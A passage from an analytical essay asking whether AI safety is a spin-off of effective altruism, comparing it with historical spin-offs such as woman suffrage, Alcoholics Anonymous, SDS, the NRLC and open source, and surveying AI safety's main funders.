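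The directory also tends to favour mainstream groups, and new organisations took about three years on average to appear in it. More important for AI safety, Minkoff counted only membership organisations and left out nonprofits run by staff. This was reasonable, since direct participation is part of what makes a movement organisation distinctive, but many AI safety organisations are run by staff. MIRI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for example, compete for grants and a small number of qualified researchers rather than for dues-paying members, so crowding might set in much earlier or much later than it did among women's associations.

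Minkoff could not observe what happens to a spin-off when its parent's organisations close, because the population of national Black organisations was stable while the women's movement developed. More data of the same kind would not fill this gap. Her equation could be used to predict that ten fewer parent organisations would reduce foundings by about 17%, but that would assume that losing organisations has the reverse effect of gaining them. The losses might have little effect on a spin-off that already has its own funders.

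### Comparing every pair of movements

Ring-Ramirez and Earl compared every pair among 27 broad movements, including peace, abortion, animal rights and farm workers' rights, rather than choosing connected movements in advance as Minkoff had. They used newspaper reports of protests in New York State from 1960 to 1995. The 27 movements made 351 pairs, and dropping the years in which neither movement in a pair had protested left 10,511 combinations of pair and year.

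To tell agenda spillover apart from a single rally at which people happened to make both sets of demands, they used four methods, which picked out:

- a statistically significant rise from one year to the next in events combining the two movements' demands
- pairs of movements that often protested together and seldom apart
- clusters of three or more movements whose demands stayed linked for at least two years
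- movements whose demands had become associated with other movements' demands in similar ways.

Ring-Ramirez and Earl counted a pair as sharing goals in a given year if any one of the four methods identified it, which is a broad criterion. Each method found between 30 and 390 cases, and a second method agreed with the first only about 37% to 58% of the time.

They then estimated that pairs were more likely to share goals if they used similar tactics or had appeared at the same protest at least once in the previous three years. Pairs with moderate differences in status, measured by how often a movement's demands appeared alongside others, were also more likely to share goals. Shared goals were more common early in the period. Political conditions mattered less than the researchers had expected. Once they accounted for everything else, it made no clear difference whether a pair included one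 of the most prominent movements, such as civil rights or peace.

Movements were also more likely to take up each other's goals when both were active. Shared goals became more likely as the less active movement in a pair protested more, up to about 44 events a year, going by the published coefficients. This is some evidence against the idea that influence usually means a strong movement absorbing a dying one, but the study did not measure whether either movement grew or shrank afterwards.

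It also recorded only whether two movements came to share goals, not which of them had changed. This matters for EA and AI safety because each influenced the other. Newspaper reports of protests would also not have covered most of that influence, which happened through grant decisions, online forums and career advice.

### Civil rights and strikes

A movement can also influence an older one. In *How the Civil Rights Movement Revitalized Labor Militancy* (2002), Isaac and Christiansen used statistical models of change over time to test whether civil rights activism had renewed militancy in American trade unions, which were long established by the 1950s. They found that it had encouraged workers to challenge their employers and sometimes their own union leaders. The effect was stronger in the public sector than in private companies, and it varied with the type of action and the phase of the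 movement.

This relationship may fit AI safety better than the usual model of a parent movement and its spin-off. Unions had their own members and traditions before the civil rights movement began, just as the Singularity Institute and its supporters existed before EA. In both cases, the newer movement could strengthen the older one without having created it.

Isaac, Christiansen and colleagues (1998), in *Temporally Recursive Regression and Social Historical Inquiry*, show in more detail how such an effect can come and go. They analysed yearly data on American public-sector strikes from 1947 to 1981, first using the standard approach of fitting one equation to the whole period. Civil rights protests seemed to have no significant effect on strikes, while the urban revolts of the 1960s seemed to increase them.

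They then repeated the calculation for 1948 to 1960, 1948 to 1961, and so on up to 1981. The average for the whole period had completely hidden the contribution of civil rights protests, which had a positive effect in the equations ending in 1965 or earlier but not in later ones. The effect peaked in the equation ending in 1961, where 1% more protest was associated with about 1.6% more public-sector strike activity. The effect of the urban revolts appeared abruptly in 1966, weakened from 1967 and was gone after about 1973.

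The exact sizes of these effects are unreliable. The first equation estimates eight coefficients from 13 years of data, and for the shorter periods the researchers accepted a looser standard of statistical significance than usual. Adding just one year, 1967, cut the estimated effect of the revolts from 0.38 to 0.06. The order of events still fits the history, since the protest effect is concentrated in the years when the southern civil rights movement was at its height. Minkoff's equations assume the same relationship throughout 1955 to 1985, so they may also average over periods in which the relationship differed.

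*Takin' It from the Streets* (Isaac, McDonald and Lukasik, 2006) later concluded that the wider protest movements of the 1960s had also helped unions to grow, above all in the public sector. *Movement for Black Lives at Work?* tested whether Black Lives Matter demonstrations had a similar effect on strikes and worker protests over 105 weeks in 2021 and 2022. Only about 5% of these actions included demands for racial justice, but those that did became more common after weeks with more demonstrations, and they seemed in turn to encourage action over other grievances. The study found much weaker evidence that general labour unrest had produced the racial justice demands. Weekly data make it easier to see what came first, but the study covers only two years, starting after the enormous wave of demonstrations in 2020 had passed.

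The most useful finding for AI safety is that the boost civil rights activism gave to strikes faded as the activism did. The unions survived because they had never depended on civil rights activists to exist, but they lost the extra militancy. If EA's contribution to AI safety was partly energy and urgency, AI safety might continue without EA but be less active than it is now.

### Growth at the parent's expense

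Of these studies, only Minkoff's directly tests whether a spin-off harms its parent, and it found no sign of harm. The strike studies examine influence in only one direction, and Ring-Ramirez and Earl measured shared goals. The statistical evidence that spin-offs don't grow at their parents' expense therefore comes from one pair of movements over 31 years.

The result may not carry over to EA, because the civil rights and women's movements appealed to largely different groups of people. Only 50 of Minkoff's 402 women's organisations represented women of colour. But EA and AI safety have recruited many of the same students and asked many of the same donors for money, and someone who takes a job in AI safety has less time to work on malaria. Minkoff thought competition might be stronger where constituencies overlap, and gave the women's movement and the campaign for abortion rights as a possible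 example. The spillout that Hadden and Tarrow described also happened between movements that shared activists.

However, her comparison is a reason to be cautious about blaming EA's troubles on the growth of AI safety. If EA shrank while AI safety grew, the two trends would be negatively correlated, much like feminist and Black protest, whose correlation of −0.60 turned out to be weak evidence of displacement. EA has had other problems, including the collapse of FTX, that would have hurt it even if AI safety had never become popular.

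Counting organisations might also miss the kind of loss to EA that seems most likely, in which an organisation stays open and keeps its staff but moves most of its work to AI. 80,000 Hours has done roughly that. A census like Minkoff's would still count it as one EA organisation, as in 2011, even though its advice would now send far more people into AI safety than into global health.

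## Five historical spin-offs: what they kept and what they lost

Counts of protests and organisations can show whether two movements grew together, but they give little evidence of what people took with them when they left one for the other. To learn that, we have to look at particular separations. The five cases are all American. The woman suffrage movement broke with the abolitionists in 1869. Alcoholics Anonymous (A.A.) left a Christian revival movement between 1937 and 1939. Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) left its sponsor in 1965, the National Right to Life Committee (NRLC) separated from the Catholic bishops in 1973, and open source software split from the free software movement in 1998.

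### Woman suffrage after abolition

Abolitionism gave many American women their first training in public politics. Ms. Magazine's *The Abolitionist Origins of American Feminism* (2026) describes how Black women such as Maria W. Stewart spoke publicly against slavery, how Black women in Salem founded the first female antislavery society, and how the Quaker abolitionist Lucretia Mott linked slavery with the position of women. Women's rights campaigners also took their main argument from abolition. The abolitionist Angelina Grimké held that human rights did not depend on sex.

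In 1840 the organisers of an antislavery convention in London refused to seat women as delegates. Lucretia Mott met Elizabeth Cady Stanton there, and in 1848 they helped call the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, New York. During the Civil War, Stanton and Susan B. Anthony ran a petition against slavery that collected nearly 400,000 signatures. Bequests from wealthy abolitionists paid for some of the early women's rights work.

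After the war the two causes shared an organisation, the American Equal Rights Association, which sought the vote for Black Americans and for women. The historian Ellen DuBois, in *Reconstruction and the Battle for Women Suffrage*, traces the end of the alliance to the Fifteenth Amendment, which Congress passed in 1869 and the states ratified a year later. It forbade states to deny anyone the vote because of "race, color or previous condition of servitude", but still let them deny it because of sex. The two movements came to oppose each other openly, and the women's movement itself split.

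Stanton and Anthony opposed the amendment, sometimes in openly racist terms, and founded the National Woman Suffrage Association in May 1869. Lucy Stone and others who supported it founded the American Woman Suffrage Association that November. Most abolitionist leaders thought Black men needed the vote too urgently to wait until women could get it too. One of them, Wendell Phillips, helped control the bequests and kept much of the money from the women's suffrage campaign.

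DuBois's *Feminism and Suffrage* (1999, first published in 1978) credits the break with abolitionists for creating an independent suffrage movement. According to Kirkus Reviews' review of the first edition (1978), the book argues that the quarrels of the period cut women's "old dependent ties with abolitionists", and suffrage became a mass movement of women seeking their own vote. On this view, even the rivalry between the two suffrage associations helped, since each recruited its own supporters.

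A suffrage organisation could also survive without breaking from the abolitionists, and independence was not obviously the better course. Losing the abolitionists' money pushed Stanton and Anthony towards a worse patron, George Francis Train, a rich and openly racist Democrat who financed their newspaper, *The Revolution*. His funding soon ran out, and Anthony gave up the paper in 1870 with debts of about $10,000. Stone's association stayed on good terms with its abolitionist allies, and its newspaper, the *Woman's Journal*, lasted for decades.

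The suffragists kept the abolitionists' methods (petitions, lecture tours, conventions) and many of their trained organisers. Stanton's wing dropped the commitment to Black freedom at once. After the two suffrage associations merged in 1890, the new body increasingly courted white southerners and kept Black women at a distance, so in time the whole movement largely dropped that commitment. The association grew slowly, from about 13,000 paying members in 1893 to a claimed total of about two million by 1917, three years before women won the vote nationally.

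Women's suffrage is also the only one of the five cases in which the parent movement largely disappeared. The American Anti-Slavery Society disbanded in 1870, considering its work done. The suffrage movement survived but stayed small for a generation.

### Alcoholics Anonymous and the Oxford Group

The Oxford Group was a Christian revival movement led by an American minister, Frank Buchman. Its members tried to change the world by changing individuals, through confession, making amends, and listening in silence for God's guidance. Bill Wilson, a New York stockbroker with a severe drinking problem, got sober among them in December 1934 and began to help other alcoholics. In 1935 he met Bob Smith, an Ohio surgeon, who also stopped drinking.

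The work was tiny at first. According to *The Evolution of Alcoholics Anonymous* (AA Agnostica, 2022), an early member's memoir, Wilson's first real convert in New York, in late 1935, was Hank Parkhurst, a former sales manager at Standard Oil of New Jersey. By the end of 1936, three men led the effort there, and they still regarded it as Oxford Group work.

In a 1960 statement, *Bill Wilson on the Oxford Group*, Wilson credited his doctor and two friends with the idea behind A.A.'s first step, that alcoholics are powerless over alcohol. He wrote that the rest of the Twelve Steps came directly from Oxford Group teachings on examining one's conscience, confession, restitution, helping others and prayer.

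Wilson objected mostly to how the Oxford Group treated people. Its members evangelised aggressively and expected newcomers to reach absolute purity, unselfishness, honesty and love almost immediately. Teams of older members received "guidance" about how newcomers should live, and were cold to those who ignored it. One team told Wilson to stop working with alcoholics. Other members disliked the private meetings he held at his home in Brooklyn. AA Cleveland's *How Oxford Group Criticism Spawned the Twelve Steps* (2020) reports that they called the Wilsons "not Maximum", meaning not fully committed.

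Wilson said his "basic reason" for leaving was that the Catholic Church had forbidden its members to attend Oxford Group meetings, so A.A. could not recruit Catholics under the Group's name. This explanation needs some caution because he gave it 23 years after the break, and it appeared in a publication of a Catholic clergy conference on alcoholism, whose readers had a particular interest in it. *From William Schaberg's Writing The Big Book, Pages 134-136* (Schaberg, 2023) summarises a letter Wilson wrote a little over three years after the break, which gave at least eight reasons, starting with aggressive evangelism.

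The alcoholics separated from the Oxford Group town by town. Schaberg quotes two former members who placed New York's decision in the spring of 1937, while AA Cleveland dates the Wilsons' last meetings to that August. In Ohio, Smith's alcoholics stayed. Clarence Snyder, one of them, from Cleveland, finally told the Akron Oxford Group that his contingent was leaving to form a group for alcoholics and their families only. According to AA Agnostica's *Washingtonian Forebears of Alcoholics Anonymous* (2012), Smith firmly opposed the idea, and the Oxford Group sent people to break up the new group's meeting on 11 May 1939. Snyder took the group's name from the book *Alcoholics Anonymous*, which Wilson and the others had just published.

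Akron followed in October 1939, according to *Two Fellowships Emerge*, an account of the early groups. Its members had stayed much closer to Oxford Group practice. They read the Bible at meetings, sought guidance in morning prayers, and admitted people to meetings only after an act of surrender to God. Chesnut (2017) dates the end of these practices in Akron to a 1942 manual, but A.A. there still circulates a pamphlet on the four absolutes. Branches of a spin-off can thus differ in what they drop, and a branch can keep its parent organisation's habits for years after leaving.

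A.A. kept the Oxford Group's personal programme, its small meetings and its practice of one sufferer helping another. It dropped the mission to change the world, the deference to guidance from senior members and the courting of prominent people. It also came to refuse outside donations, so that no patron could direct it. After more than four years of work, A.A. had three small groups, in Akron, New York and Cleveland, according to its *Historical Data*. Membership jumped after a national magazine article in 1941, and A.A. now estimates it at about two million, although it keeps no central list. The Oxford Group renamed itself Moral Re-Armament in 1938 and is now far less well known than A.A.

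### Students for a Democratic Society

SDS began as the student branch of the much older League for Industrial Democracy (LID) and took its new name in 1960. *The Roots, 1905–1960*, an appendix to Kirkpatrick Sale's history of SDS, traces the league back to the Intercollegiate Socialist Society, which the novelist Upton Sinclair started because he thought professors were not teaching students about socialism.

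By then the LID was a small body that published and lectured on social-democratic ideas and had friends in the trade unions. Sale, in the chapter *Fall 1960–Fall 1961*, writes that its battles with Communists in the 1930s and 1940s had left it strongly anti-Communist. The LID supplied SDS with an office, some money, respectable contacts and a legal home. The second article of the *SDS Constitution* (1962) provided for affiliation with the LID, a tax-exempt educational foundation.

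The LID's leaders soon quarrelled with the students over Communism. In 1962 SDS adopted the Port Huron Statement, a manifesto for "participatory democracy", which the leaders thought too soft on the Soviet Union. They summoned the students to explain themselves and changed the locks on the students' office. Connexions, an online archive of activist history, quotes a participant's complaint that the LID wanted SDS to declare the United States blameless for the nuclear arms race.

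SDS then planned a national demonstration against the Vietnam War for the spring of 1965 and refused to limit who could attend or what signs they could carry. At its convention that summer, it deleted the clause that excluded Communists. According to the annotated text of Students for a Democratic Society's *SDS Constitution*, the original proposed a programme opposed to "authoritarian movements both of Communism and the domestic Right". From 1965 it called only for a programme "whose methods embody the democratic vision".

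The students had a grievance too, because the LID's tax status barred it from political activity, which was most of what SDS wanted to do. The two sides held talks in Chicago and New York that summer and parted in the autumn. SDS dropped its article on affiliation in 1966.

SDS grew rapidly after it separated from the LID. Sale's *Spring 1966* describes the University of Chicago chapter, whose membership rose sharply in the autumn of 1965. In May 1966 the chapter led a protest against using students' class rank to decide whom to draft, and similar disruptions broke out at about a dozen universities. *Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) and the Birth of the New Left*, from the conservative watchdog Capital Research Center, gives SDS an estimated membership of more than 100,000 on as many as 400 campuses at its peak in 1968 and 1969.

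The centre puts SDS's budget at nearly $850,000 a year in 2019 dollars, or very roughly $120,000 at the time. If the membership estimate is right, that is little more than a dollar per member. The centre cites the FBI director J. Edgar Hoover for the claim that most of the money came in small gifts. SDS had replaced its parent's money, but its staff and budget were very small for its membership.

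SDS split in June 1969 at its convention in Chicago. Progressive Labor, a disciplined Maoist party, had been sending its members into SDS since 1966 and had become a powerful bloc. The outgoing national officers walked out, held their own meeting and announced that they had expelled the party. Within nine days of the walkout there were two newspapers called *New Left Notes*. The officers' side published *National Convention Expels Racist PL, and Elects New Officers* (New Left Notes, 1969). Their opponents, in the other paper (New Left Notes, 1969), put the walkout at about a third of the convention, though they had a reason to understate it. A contemporary report in the Encyclopedia of Anti-Revisionism On-Line pointed out that the SDS constitution still described a civil libertarian organisation. The officers' faction, soon known as Weatherman, turned to violence and closed the national office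 early in 1970.

The break with the LID may be to blame. The clause that SDS deleted in 1965 would have given it grounds to keep Progressive Labor out, and the LID's veterans had lived through this kind of fight, unlike the students, who had only a few years' experience. This matches Staggenborg's observation that new activists can lose touch with the political experience of the founding generation.

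But the clause can't fully explain the collapse. The faction that expelled Progressive Labor was also revolutionary by 1969, and the war had radicalised its members with little help from infiltrators. If SDS had stayed loyal to the LID, it might well have avoided collapse, but only by remaining small. The causes SDS served also survived its collapse. Other groups continued to oppose the war, and some of the largest student strikes came in 1970, after the national office had closed.

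### The National Right to Life Committee and the bishops

According to Women and Social Movements' *National Right to Life Committee*, members of the National Conference of Catholic Bishops recruited activists to form the NRLC in 1968 to support local groups opposing changes to state abortion laws. About 250 such groups had affiliated by mid-1972. The NRLC belonged to the bishops' Family Life Bureau, which funded and staffed it. In late 1972, the NRLC had only two full-time and two part-time employees.

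People dispute whether the bishops created the whole movement, much as they dispute whether EA created AI safety. In her history dissertation, *Rallying the Right-to-Lifers*, Vander Broek (2018) rejects the view that the right-to-life movement was simply a project of the Catholic hierarchy. One of her main cases is Minnesota Citizens Concerned for Life, which an obstetrician and about 25 others formed in 1967 after a state senate hearing. She shows convincingly that state groups did much of the organising, but the one national body they shared belonged to the Church.

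State leaders began asking for an independent national organisation in August 1970, because opponents dismissed them as agents of the bishops and non-Catholics were reluctant to join. In July 1972 the Minnesotans sent the NRLC's staff Mecklenburg and Lampe's *A Tentative Plan for a National Pro-Life Organization* (1972), which proposed a house of about 200 delegates, allotted among the states by population, with each seat conditional on a contribution. Contributions of $500 a seat would raise $100,000 a year, and contributions of $1,000 would raise $200,000. Michael Taylor, the NRLC's executive secretary, thought the plan premature and suggested a cheaper start, with $20,000 in the first two months and $40,000 over the following ten.

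The two sides met in Washington on 9 December 1972. Father James McHugh of the Family Life Bureau warned that the money the bureau spent on right-to-life work would never pass outside the control of the existing NRLC. Later that day he softened this, saying that the bureau would not withdraw funds it had already invested if the meeting agreed on a plan. Jack Willke wanted a new name to lose the "Catholic" label, while another participant preferred the old one. They decided to make the NRLC a separate legal body by April 1973. They asked every participating group for seed money but couldn't agree on how much was needed.

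On 22 January 1973 the Supreme Court's decision in *Roe v. Wade* legalised abortion nationally, and a separation that had been discussed for two years became urgent. Engel (1973), who ran a separate group called the U.S. Coalition for Life, complained that the organisers had not invited it to the March meeting to settle the new structure. In a letter in the same archive file, McHugh told the board that he would stay away so that the others would have more freedom. In another, the Boston surgeon Mildred Jefferson proposed that state groups fund the national office according to their size. She saw no need for less Catholic participation but asked for more from other churches. The new organisation took shape at a convention in Detroit that June. In its leaflet *Two Sides of the Coin* (1973), the committee claimed affiliates in all fifty states.

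The Church still had influence over the movement after it left the Church's structure. Marjory Mecklenburg, a Methodist who chaired the new board, wrote in September 1973 that the Catholic hierarchy seemed "locked into a power struggle with us". She also passed on a second-hand story that one of McHugh's confidants had asked whether Protestants would serve as "window dressing" if the Church came up with $20 million. Catholics on the other side accused her of using her Protestantism to silence them. The main archive for these events is the papers of Mecklenburg's circle, so the Catholic side of the quarrel is less well documented.

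Birth control was the sharpest disagreement about policy. Many Protestants wanted to promote contraception as an alternative to abortion, but Catholic teaching forbade contraception. In 1974 the NRLC declared itself neutral on the issue. Mecklenburg and several others resigned that August and founded American Citizens Concerned for Life, to work for family planning, adoption, maternal health insurance and protection for pregnant workers. Vander Broek argues that this second split helped the movement by releasing tension and letting each group pursue its own laws. DuBois made a similar claim about the rival suffrage associations. Neither claim is easy to check, because each depends on how a united organisation would have fared.

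The NRLC kept its name, its state affiliates, its annual convention and, at first, its executive secretary. It dropped the Church's control and the Church's teaching on contraception, and concentrated on a constitutional amendment to ban abortion. In time it became the country's leading anti-abortion organisation. Lehman and Phelps's legal encyclopedia entry, *National Right to Life Committee*, lists more than 7 million members, 3,000 local chapters and an annual budget above $9 million. That membership would be about one American in forty, so the figure presumably counts supporters very generously.

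The NRLC's success is nonetheless weak evidence that a spin-off can survive its parent's withdrawal, because the bishops never withdrew from the cause. They set up their own lobby, the National Committee for a Human Life Amendment, in January 1974, according to Abyssum's *Bishop James T. McHugh* (2021), a polemical Catholic source. Taylor later ran the committee, and Catholic parishes kept supplying members to the wider movement.

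### Open source and free software

Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced the GNU project in 1983. He wanted a complete operating system that anyone could run, study, change and share, and he thought it morally wrong for companies to deny users those freedoms. In 1985 he founded the Free Software Foundation, whose most important invention was the GNU General Public License. The licence lets anyone alter and distribute a program, but anyone who distributes an altered version must pass on the same rights. In 1992 the Finnish student Linus Torvalds adopted the licence for Linux, the core of an operating system that thousands of volunteers were soon improving.

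Free software supplied the later movement with code, a legal tool and a large pool of programmers used to working together over the internet, but not with a way to talk to companies. In English, "free" suggests that something costs nothing, and many managers disliked hearing that their products were unethical. In January 1998 the browser company Netscape announced that it would publish its source code. A small group met in Palo Alto on 3 February to decide how to use the opportunity, and one of them, Christine Peterson, suggested the term "open source". Within weeks the programmers Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens had founded the Open Source Initiative.

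Open source and free software differed almost entirely in the arguments made for them. Perens wrote the official definition of open source by adapting guidelines he had drafted for Debian, a free operating system built by volunteers, and nearly every licence that meets it also counts as free software. The same programmers often worked on both sides. But Raymond and his allies argued that open development produced more reliable software at lower cost, and left out the claim that users had a right to it. Stallman rejected the new term because he thought it discarded the reason for the work. Perens came to a similar view within a year and left the Open Source Initiative in 1999, arguing that it had played down the importance of freedom too much.

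Open source succeeded in becoming very widely used. Companies that had been hostile to free software came to depend on it and paid many of the people who wrote it. In 2019 IBM bought Red Hat, which sold support for Linux, for about $34 billion. The Free Software Foundation continues as a small charity. Stallman's moral aim did much less well, since a company can build a phone or an online service on open code and still prevent its customers from changing the software.

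### Comparing the five

| Spin-off and parent | What the parent supplied | Why they parted | What the spin-off kept | What it dropped | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman suffrage, from abolition, 1869 | Training, allies, bequests, the argument from human rights | The Fifteenth Amendment gave the vote to Black men but not to women | Petitions, lectures, conventions, organisers | Commitment to Black freedom: one wing at once, most of the movement later | Small for decades, about two million members by 1917, national vote in 1920 |
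| Alcoholics Anonymous, from the Oxford Group, 1937–39 | A personal programme, meetings, first members | Pressure on newcomers, objections to separate work with alcoholics, the bar on Catholics | Confession, amends, prayer, mutual help | The world mission, the absolutes (except in Akron), senior members' authority | About two million members |
| SDS, from the League for Industrial Democracy, 1965 | Office, money, contacts, tax-exempt status | Exclusion of Communists, limits on political activity | Name, campus chapters, young leaders | Anti-Communism, the restriction to education | Perhaps 100,000 members by 1968–69, then collapse |
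| NRLC, from the Catholic bishops, 1973 | Money, staff, a national network | The "Catholic" label, the wish to lobby and to choose its own leaders | Name, state affiliates, conventions | Church control, the position on birth control | The largest US anti-abortion organisation, beside a separate bishops' lobby |
| Open source, from free software, 1998 | Code, licences, volunteer programmers | Businesses disliked the name and the moral claim | Code, licences, programmers | The claim that users have a right to software freedom | Standard practice across the software industry |

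Judging from the table, spin-offs seem to keep their parent's methods, networks and trained people but drop its wider moral programme. The first claim is close to true by definition, because people who leave one movement to start another bring their skills and friends with them, and a group that inherited nothing would hardly count as a spin-off. Only the claim that spin-offs drop the wider moral programme could turn out to be false.

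The pattern of dropping the parent movement's wider programme holds well for A.A. and open source. It holds for the NRLC on birth control, although the NRLC had always worked on abortion alone and so had less to give up. Woman suffrage fits in the long run, but Stone's wing remained allied with abolitionists for years. SDS doesn't fit. It dropped a restriction and then took on a broader programme than the LID's, moving from campus education to the war, poverty and racism, and finally to revolution.

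Keeping a movement's methods can also preserve some of its values. A programmer who cares nothing for Stallman's ethics must still pass on users' rights when distributing a modified version of code released under Stallman's licence. The Twelve Steps contain a good deal of the Oxford Group's religion. Both spin-offs therefore kept some of the original values along with the technique.

All five spin-offs dropped whatever stood between them and the recruits or allies they most wanted. A.A. left a movement that Catholics could not join, and the NRLC left a Church that put Protestants off. Open source advocates wanted companies, SDS wanted every opponent of the war whatever their politics, and Stanton's suffragists wanted support from people who had no interest in Black rights. Wilson and the people who chose the term "open source" gave this reason almost explicitly, and it is nearly explicit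 in the minutes of the 1972 meeting. If AI safety drops parts of EA, this pattern suggests it will first drop whatever discourages the people it now hopes to recruit.

The new allies could harm a movement. SDS admitted the party that helped destroy it, the suffragists took money from Train and later accommodated segregationists, and open source gained sponsors with little interest in users' freedom. A.A. is the clearest exception, perhaps because it refused large gifts and had no political programme for others to take over.

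All five spin-offs found other funding when they left, though not always at once or from good sources. SDS and A.A. came to rely mainly on small contributions, the NRLC on state groups and their supporters, and open source on companies. The suffragists fared worst in replacing their funding. In two cases the parent's legal position was part of the difficulty. The LID's tax exemption prevented SDS from engaging in politics under its name, and at the 1972 meeting the NRLC's chairman argued that a separate corporation could raise money for lobbying more easily than a group dependent on the Church.

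Surges of outside interest probably explain more of these groups' growth than independence does, though a group still tied to its parent might have been less able to use them. Several of the separations came just before or during such a surge. The war in Vietnam escalated as SDS left the LID, the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* a month after the right-to-lifers voted to incorporate, and the commercial internet was taking off when open source got its name. A.A. had no comparable event in 1937 and stayed tiny until the magazine article four years later.

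### What five cases cannot prove

Read generously, the table shows that four of the five spin-offs dropped their parent's wider programme. With only five cases, such a result would turn up quite often even if there were no tendency. If each spin-off were equally likely to keep the programme or drop it, the chance that four or more would drop it is 6 in 32, or about 19%.

The same problem makes it hard to tell whether SDS collapsed because it broadened its aims. The other four spin-offs kept to one aim or narrowed it and lasted for decades, while SDS fell apart within four years. But if one of the five was bound to collapse for unrelated reasons, there was a one in five chance that it would be the one that broadened its aims. SDS may also have collapsed because its members were students, most of whom would leave within a few years anyway, or because it had very little money per member.

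The cases are also not quite comparable, because SDS and the NRLC were single organisations, while woman suffrage and open source were movements containing many. An organisation can collapse while its movement continues, which is roughly what happened in 1969, when SDS fell apart but opposition to the Vietnam War did not. If the National Woman Suffrage Association had collapsed in 1872, woman suffrage would probably still appear in the table as a success.

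The most serious difficulty is that people write histories of spin-offs that became important. Nobody compiled an archive for the many student leagues, temperance clubs and reform committees that left a parent organisation, failed to replace its money and closed within two years. Four of the five spin-offs here lasted, but that is almost no evidence of a new spin-off's odds of survival, because lasting is one reason anyone remembers them. The spin-offs that failed may have dropped their parents' wider programmes just as often, in which case dropping them would not have helped any spin-off survive.

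The table leaves out the Washingtonians, a society that six drinkers founded in Baltimore in 1840. They are the main subject of the AA Agnostica article that describes Snyder's break. They took the pledge of abstinence from the existing temperance movement and added the idea of drunkards helping one another, almost a century before A.A. did. They claimed several hundred thousand pledges within a few years, but most of their societies had disappeared by the end of the decade, and they are now little known outside histories of temperance and recovery. Adding them to the table would raise the number of collapses from one in five to two in six, and both collapsed groups grew very fast.

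## Funding and founding records: who pays for AI safety and who built its organisations

When anti-abortion campaigners broke with the Catholic bishops, they had only a small national office to pay for. AI safety would have far more funding to replace if it broke with effective altruism. Coefficient Giving, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. That is over half of the philanthropic money counted so far.

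### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). The couple came to large-scale giving through EA. According to the entry *Coefficient Giving* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Peter Singer's book *The Life You Can Save* inspired them.

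Open Philanthropy's published reasons for renaming itself Coefficient Giving are about donors, although the new name could look like a step away from EA. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director wrote that for most of its history it had worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and that many outsiders thought the two were the same. Advising other donors had since become a core part of its work, and people also confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organisations. It has turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join.

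Coefficient Giving kept its method of choosing causes when it changed its name. Its announcement (Coefficient Giving, 2025) listed its criteria as importance, neglectedness and tractability, which EAs also use to prioritise causes. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from the charitable funding platform Manifund, it also still has an open call for programmes and events on effective altruism. The renaming is therefore poor evidence that AI safety's main donor has left EA.

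The search for other donors has also changed little for AI so far. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that donors other than Good Ventures gave over $200 million on its advice in 2025, more than double the previous year. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that most of the outside money of the past two years had gone to global health. In a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient staff put Good Ventures' own AI giving in 2026 at around $1 billion and said Coefficient was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give.

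In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work reported commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up institutions) of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Her two main reasons for the increase were that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner and that organisations need time to grow before a possible wave of new donors arrives.

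The public database of these grants lags well behind. Manifund found only about $287 million for 2026 in the two relevant funds, and a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, was missing. The totals also count each grant in full in the year Coefficient promises it. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, will receive its grant of more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, will receive $68 million over three. The field's annual spending is therefore lower than a billion-dollar year of grants suggests.

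### Tallinn and the smaller funds

Jaan Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began in 2019. Outside evaluators recommend which applicants it should support. The fund's totals were $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. The analysis *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of the 2025 total at 86%.

The total rose to $64 million in 2026 because Moskovitz, AI safety's largest donor, joined the main round as a second donor and gave $29.0 million. Tallinn, the field's second-best-known donor, held steady in this round, giving $34.1 million, about what the whole fund had given the year before.

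Several newer or less visible funds now give on a similar scale:

- Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, advises wealthy donors. It directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and aimed to move $200 million in 2026.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, some of it to animal welfare and other causes.
- The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees. It expects to reach about $100 million in 2026.
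- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which a former BlackRock portfolio manager runs almost alone, gave roughly $15 million in 2025 by Manifund's estimate.
- Lightcone Commons, a joint grant round that Oliver Habryka of LessWrong launched in 2026, expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Tallinn and Moskovitz both contribute.

The fund most clearly labelled as EA is among the smallest. The Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. EA Funds closed it in August 2026 and replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund. The outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy, and several plan to continue through Lightcone Commons and another fund outside EA Funds. This is a small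 separation like those in the historical spin-offs, with experienced people leaving an institution whose rules got in their way.

The Future of Life Institute's grants are small relative to its wealth. In 2021 it received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Its published grants for 2025 came to $7.1 million, about 1% of that amount. The largest went to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment.

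### Governments, companies and large foundations

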